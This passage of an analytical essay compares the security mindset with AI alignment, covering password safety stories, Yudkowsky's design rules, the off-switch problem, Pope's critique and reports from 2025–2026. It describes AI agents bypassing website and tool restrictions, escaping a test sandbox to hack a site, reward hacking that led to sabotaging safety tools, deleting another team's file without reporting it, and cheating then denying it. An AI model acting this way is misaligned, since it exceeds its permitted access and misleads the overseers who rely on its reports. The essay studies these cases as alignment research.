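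Another commenter, who had discussed the sequel with Yudkowsky before it came out, agreed that he had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable. The commenter thought Yudkowsky wanted to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention, not to defend it in detail. Coral's claim that many people can't learn the deeper skill is best read as a guess from experience.

### Training the first skill

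Teachers have developed exercises for ordinary paranoia. Coral mentions classes in which students attack everyday systems outside computing, like the University of Washington course that Schneier praised. She also describes a professor who asked "What are the first 100 digits of pi?" on a test. Hardly anyone knows them, so students have to cheat, which requires looking at the exam as an attacker would and noticing what the supervisor isn't checking.

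Such exercises show that people can practise the skill, but not how much practice improves it. Neither Coral nor her critics cite a study that measured students before and after a course and compared them with students who didn't take it. To test the deeper skill, such a study would have to give people an unfamiliar design and count the hidden assumptions they find, or ask them to redesign it so that it relies on fewer.

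### Writing down the safety story

Amber asks how someone could train the deeper skill. Coral suggests an exercise, which she calls "screwy" and doubts will work. In it, the designer writes down the safety story, checks that it includes every factual assumption, and then considers whether each assumption is really believable.

Amber begins with the assumption that the login system keeps out attackers. Coral rejects this because it amounts to assuming that the system works. She wants facts whose truth doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about security. Amber suggests that the password is too hard to guess, then that it has high enough entropy, but "too hard" and "enough" depend on what the owner wants. When Amber replaces "enough" with "sufficient", Coral objects that this is only a synonym.

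Coral finally supplies two statements herself. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. If the passwords are random, these numbers give the attacker's chance of success:

10¹² ÷ 2⁵⁰ = 10¹² ÷ (1.13 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.09%.

The owner can now decide whether a risk of about 1 in 1,100 is acceptable, a question that the word "enough" had hidden.

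Amber notices that "can" is still about the attacker's failure, so Coral breaks the second statement down further. The system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. In 30 days this allows at most

300,000 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses,

which is below a trillion. The calculation assumes that the one-second limit applies to each connection separately. If it applied to each account, an attacker could make only about 2.6 million guesses a month at any one account, however many connections were open. Coral's sentence doesn't settle which limit she means, and a programmer would have to.

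A more serious gap is that all three statements cover only guesses made through the login page. A thief who has copied the file of password hashes can guess without the page's limits. At an assumed billion guesses a second, trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities takes about 13 days. Coral discusses this thief earlier in the dialogue, but her list omits the assumption that nobody has the file. The table compares the two situations for random passwords.

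| Password | Entropy | Chance that a trillion guesses succeed | Time to try every password at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words from a list of 2,048 | 44 bits | 5.7% | 4.9 hours |
| Coral's minimum | 50 bits | 0.09% | 13 days |
| Five words | 55 bits | 0.003% | 14 months |
| Six words | 66 bits | 0.000001% | 2,300 years |

A billion guesses a second is a modest assumption, since NIST says attackers can compute many billions of hashes a second. Besides a slow hash, NIST recommends mixing a secret key into the hash and storing the key separately from the password file, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who has only the file then can't test guesses. The key is similar to Amber's hidden key, but it is a second defence behind the hash.

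The first statement has a problem too. Four random words, as in "correct horse battery staple", fall short of Coral's 50 bits. If people choose their own passwords, the owner has no good way of knowing whether every password has 50 bits. The owner can make the statement true by having the computer choose the passwords, but this annoys the users. Even then, the story depends on attackers having to guess. NIST notes that tricking users into revealing their passwords, or recording their keystrokes, works just as well on complex passwords as on simple ones.

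The exercise is useful for checking a design because it turns vague confidence into numbers, and someone else can then look for what is missing. It is less clear whether it also makes people better at finding assumptions on their own. Coral says she is "wildly guessing" that it might.

### Principles and proofs

The commenter who had taken the security class thought the deeper skill was already more teachable than Coral suggests. The class taught general principles, such as giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs, and forbidding whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. The commenter recognised both in the dialogue, and thought it might contain a few that weren't on the class's list, such as treating unexpected behaviour as evidence that the programmer's model of the system is wrong. Coral could fairly answer that hearing a principle is different from applying it to a new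 system. The commenter suggested collecting real examples of each principle and rereading them before looking for flaws. The commenter also suggested writing a whole program without testing it, finding as many bugs as possible by reading it, and then running it to see how many are left, and had become much better at this with practice.

Percival (2008), in *Security is Mathematics*, replied to Schneier's essay that university mathematics departments have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions. His example was a second-year course in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, that he took at Simon Fraser University in 1995. The first midterm consisted entirely of proofs, and a proof was wrong if it made even one unjustified assumption, such as that the limit being calculated existed. The average mark was 29%, and only three of about 40 students scored above 50%.

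The habit Percival describes is closer to Coral's deeper skill than to ordinary paranoia, because writing a proof doesn't involve imagining an attacker. In software, he explains, most serious security flaws involve rare events, such as a huge input or a connection that closes at the wrong moment, and he finds these cases by thinking about how he would prove his code correct. This habit could have caught the bug behind the OpenBSD crash, because anyone trying to prove that the pointer p was never NULL would have had to consider acknowledgements that start in impossible places.

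But his exam marks don't show that the course taught the habit. He says people called it the course that decides who gets a mathematics degree, so it may mostly have selected students who already thought this way. A mark of 29% on the first midterm fits Coral's view that the skill is rare. A proof also covers only what the theorem states. A programmer could prove that a login page never accepts a wrong password and still leave the password readable in memory.

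Percival's case makes it hard to believe that the deeper skill is too mysterious to teach, since students do learn to write proofs. Coral's claim that the skill is rare among programmers is plausible, but neither the password rules nor the insecure Internet establishes it. Her practical advice is sound even if the skill isn't rare. She asks ordinary paranoids to learn the deep defences that others have found, to have a professional check their reasoning, and to listen to the answer. Any programmer can now use password hashing, though very few people could have invented it. In the sequel she allows that a smart ordinary paranoid might do tolerably well on a simple system by looking up the usual defences and using software that professionals have checked. The skill's rarity matters much more in a project so new that there are no established defences to look up.

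## From secure software to aligned AI

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is a project of that kind. When he steps out of the fiction in MIRI's dialogue, he gives an argument about AI that doesn't depend on how rare the deeper skill is. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A capable AI system carries out a task by searching a large space of possible actions.
2. The search will find actions that the designers didn't imagine, and some of them will do harm.
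3. Blocking the harmful actions that the designers did imagine leaves the others open.
4. So the system's safety must not rest on guesses about what the search will find.

The argument applies wherever there is adverse optimization, even without an attacker. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an extreme example. It takes whatever actions bring it the most reward through a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's builders would control this signal and use it for training. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get even more reward by seizing control of the signal. This behavior would follow from AIXI's definition, not from a malfunction.

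A small calculation shows why capability matters here. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful in a way nobody foresaw, and that the system examines N plans at random. The chance that it comes across at least one harmful plan is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

With these made-up figures, the chance is 0.1% for a thousand plans, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. A system can therefore be safe while its search is small and become unsafe as the search grows, even if its goal stays the same. But the system will choose a harmful plan only if that plan also scores well.

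### Three design rules

Yudkowsky illustrates his conclusion with a conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think and learn about as many subjects as people can. He wanted to measure how fast an AGI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. The other person thought such rapid progress was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess how fast the AGI will improve, because code that becomes dangerous at a certain speed of improvement is the wrong code.

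Yudkowsky would instead have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, until a programmer has reviewed the result. Suppose the programmers are away for eight hours. A system that doubles its ability every hour would be 256 times as capable when they return, and one that doubles every minute would be 2⁴⁸⁰ times as capable. If the system suspends itself at the first doubling, it stops at twice its original ability in both cases. It has to check how much it has improved at every step, because checking once an hour would again depend on an assumption about speed. The rule also works only if somebody knows how to measure improvement. Yudkowsky admits that the system may fail to work as intended, but he prefers that problem to a system that hurts people even when it works.

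Yudkowsky's rule for new abilities is whitelisting, which permits only what an operator has approved in advance. Blacklisting forbids only what somebody has listed as bad, so the operator has to notice a dangerous new ability and forbid it in time. Under whitelisting, an absent or slow operator delays the project without making it less safe.

The last rule is that programmers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. For example, if they don't want an AI system to use the Internet, Yudkowsky wants them to build one that doesn't look for a way online. If they only disconnect a system that keeps looking, they are betting that it won't find a way.

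### The omnipotence test

He had developed this last rule earlier, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* and *Non-adversarial principle*, two pages on the reference website Arbital. In the test, designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. The system should remain aligned or fail safely, for instance by pausing to ask its users. If it would do something catastrophic, the designers should treat that as a bug and fix it, however unlikely such power may be. Yudkowsky compares this to rocket software that would blow up the engines when four planets line up. NASA would fix it even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century.

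No password system could pass this test, since an omniscient thief would know every password. Coral's own safety story for passwords limits the attacker to a trillion guesses. Security engineers must accept such limits because they can't choose what thieves want. Yudkowsky asks more of AI designers because they have some control over what their system searches for. If they really do have that control, the comparison with security makes alignment look harder than it is in this respect.

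A critic on Arbital asked whether a system made of many parts must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. The critic thought this would be nice but ambitious, and didn't expect such large gaps to arise unnoticed. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. The critic had also said, reasonably, that designers can state fairly precisely how large a gap is safe, much as Coral replaces "too hard to guess" with 50 bits. Coral's exercise allows factual assumptions about an attacker's power if the designer really believes them, but the omnipotence test doesn't.

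The broader non-adversarial principle is that an AGI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. Designers should first ask how to make a system that wants its off-switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. Yudkowsky still recommends guards and disconnected computers as fallbacks, just as a nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, even though nobody intends it to.

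He also explains why the principle is hard to follow. A robot can't fetch coffee after somebody switches it off, so a good enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to stay switched on. If the designers add a goal that the off-switch should exist, the robot still has an incentive to stop people from pressing it. If they add a goal that the switch be pressed whenever people want to press it, the robot has an incentive to change what people want. If they add a goal of shutting down afterwards, it may build a second robot to get the coffee. Yudkowsky calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". Coral could tell Amber to stop storing passwords because hashes already existed, but Yudkowsky has no comparable replacement for the assumption he wants to remove from AI.

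### Which networks training can reach

The dialogue's closing sentence about AI describes what a solution might look like. Yudkowsky wants to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" to a claim about training. A neural network calculates its output from a long list of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers choose a loss function L, which measures the network's errors, and a procedure called gradient descent changes the weights w in small steps that reduce the loss:

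w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old).

Here ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

Yudkowsky accepts that some weights would give a network able to figure out how to kill its programmers. He wants to claim that gradient descent on a given loss function reaches only a region of weights with certain properties, and that no weights with those properties would give such a network. If both parts of the claim are true, training can't produce one. He adds that this wording still relies too much on the language of goals, and it does, because "figure out how to kill" describes the feared outcome and not the mechanism behind it.

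The password exercise was easier because the programmer writes the mechanism. Someone who stores only hashes knows that the machine holds no passwords, because they wrote the code that discards them. Developers of a neural network write the loss function and choose the data, but the mechanism they want to exclude would arise in the weights during training. Yudkowsky doesn't name any property that would rule out K and that developers could check in a large network. Testing the network's behaviour isn't enough, because two networks can give the same answers on every test and still differ on other questions.

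AI companies have begun to write something like a safety story for their models. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Outsiders can check the stated conclusion and the written argument for it, which is what Coral wanted. But she would probably have objected to "significant" as she did to "enough". The evidence also includes an automated audit, which shows how the models behaved in the sampled cases but not what other behaviour training could produce.

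Anthropic restricted the argument to sabotage by the models and left out lesser problems such as "test-hardcoding", where a model writes code that passes the tests without doing the job. This makes the argument manageable, but Coral would treat test-hardcoding as a harmless failure and want to know which belief about the model it had disproved.

### Pope's objection

The comparison between computer security and AI alignment may be a mistake. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, criticized it in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He took the security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research, and he saw no reason to believe this. He argued that most fields aren't like security, and that machine learning is so strange that intuitions from any other field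 would mislead people.

He pointed out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptosystem. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network usually does little harm, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol produces nonsense or a security hole. For example, adding the salt to a password after hashing it makes the salt nearly useless. Researchers can also train a network on different tasks separately, record how its weights change each time, and add the changes together to get a network that is good at several tasks. They can join parts of different networks without retraining. Larger networks tend to learn faster and be more robust, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank will make the rocket explode.

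Pope also argues that gradient descent, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to defeat safeguards. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1%. But a method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time faces no such adaptation from gradient descent, so he considers it very close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack chatbots with cleverly worded prompts, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it misbehave. People aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation can make a good person act badly, but good people try to avoid such situations. He thinks it is much easier to build an AI that avoids situations that would corrupt it than one that nothing can corrupt.

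He is right about gradient descent, but how close a 99% success rate comes to solving the problem depends on how much damage one failure can do. If developers used the method to train 100 powerful systems, and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single failure might be tolerable if the other 99 systems could contain it, and disastrous otherwise.

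Pope also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He wants methods that don't create one, and notes that Yudkowsky wants the same but thinks this is much harder to do. They agree on the non-adversarial principle but disagree about how likely ordinary training is to satisfy it.

A commenter on Pope's post replied that training is a search for a network that scores well, even though the search isn't meant to trick anybody. The network it finds may be able to think about the safety measures around it. In the commenter's view, most choices of loss function and data would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset before training begins. The commenter is right to distinguish a search from an intent to trick someone, but assumes that the target is narrow, which Pope denies.

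Another commenter thought critics like Pope had mistaken the mindset for a set of good programming habits. Schneier's essay began with mail-order ants rather than software, and asking how something could fail makes sense for a neural network too. This answers the complaint that networks aren't built like cryptosystems. Pope's examples still matter, because if networks tolerate many mistakes, a false assumption may do less damage in AI than in cryptography. But they mostly concern performance on typical inputs, and a network that keeps working after somebody swaps its layers can still fail on the rare prompt that an attacker finds.

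Pope also cites evidence directly relevant to Yudkowsky's region Q. Researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. Pope took this and similar results to mean that realistic training reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and thought that training on human text would make AIs even more like people. This evidence weakens any argument that starts from how many possible minds are dangerous, but it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim, because a small region can still overlap with K.

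Pope advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions, though he didn't think this would be easy to avoid. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding tasks in a November 2025 Anthropic experiment began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. The title of Anthropic's paper attributes the change to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The experiment supports Pope's view that rewards shape values. It also gives Yudkowsky's side reason to question the assumption that developers have noticed every way to earn the reward by cheating.

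### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call the central difficulty the gap between "before," when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after," when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. This is closer to Yudkowsky's old comparison with space probes than to his comparison with cryptography. OpenBSD's developers could patch a 27-year-old bug once they knew about it, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will get that chance with a superintelligence.

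The comparison with security reappears in the book's online appendix. Yudkowsky and Soares note that today's models behave strangely when attackers give them exotic prompts, and they take this as a sign of how an AI might behave once it is smarter and in a new environment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticised the appendix in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They saw no reason to expect a superintelligence's environment to select inputs as hostilely as attackers do. That is a fair objection to using attackers' prompts as a forecast, but it doesn't address the possibility that the AI's own search leads it into unusual situations.

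Barnett and colleagues also doubted that the gap is sharp. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expected AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can notice and correct problems. They wrote that language models had become much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That record is good evidence that iteration works on failures people can see and survive. Iteration will keep working only if the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, and neither side can yet show whether they do.

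### How models behaved in 2026

By 2026, companies were using AI models as agents to carry out long tasks with software tools, which made the premise about search easier to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unplanned action by the company's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

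These cases fit Yudkowsky's premises well, because Claude found ways past restrictions instead of stopping, even though no outside attacker was steering it. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but by the non-adversarial principle the design had already failed when the model began looking for a way around the restrictions. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, since the evaluations no longer assume that the model will respect every website's limits. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, it is a fallback, because it doesn't change the model's tendency to look for ways around restrictions.

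Other incidents were more serious. In July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In September Anthropic assessed incidents in which its own models had acted harmfully during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. But the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. This is what we would expect from a search that goes too far in pursuit of an assigned task, and it gives no sign of a separate goal hostile to people.

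Such reports don't reveal how often models behave this way. The security company Gray Swan measures that in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went public in December 2026 and covers 20 models in its test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, described the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario the agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The published rates include these:

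| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates of Google DeepMind's own models differ nearly eightfold. Training a neural network to complete tasks therefore does not produce a fixed rate of cheating. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, which favours Pope and Barnett's view over the view that cheating rises steadily with capability.

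Yudkowsky would point out that the lowest rate isn't zero. At 0.8%, an agent that carries out a thousand similar tasks will cheat on about eight. The figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so it could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. If so, users whose work resembles that scenario would see the agent cheat much more often than 0.8% of the time.

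We can't infer much about systems far more capable than today's from Anthropic's cases or Gray Swan's rates, because in both, people could recognise the cheating once they looked. A much more capable system might find shortcuts that its graders don't recognise, so a fall in its measured rate of cheating could mean that it had become more honest or only that it was harder to catch. Asking the model may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it. The methods that brought cheating below 1% may still keep working as models improve. But today's agents can't resist their developers' attempts to retrain them, so we can't tell from their record whether those methods would still work across the gap that Yudkowsky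 and Soares describe.
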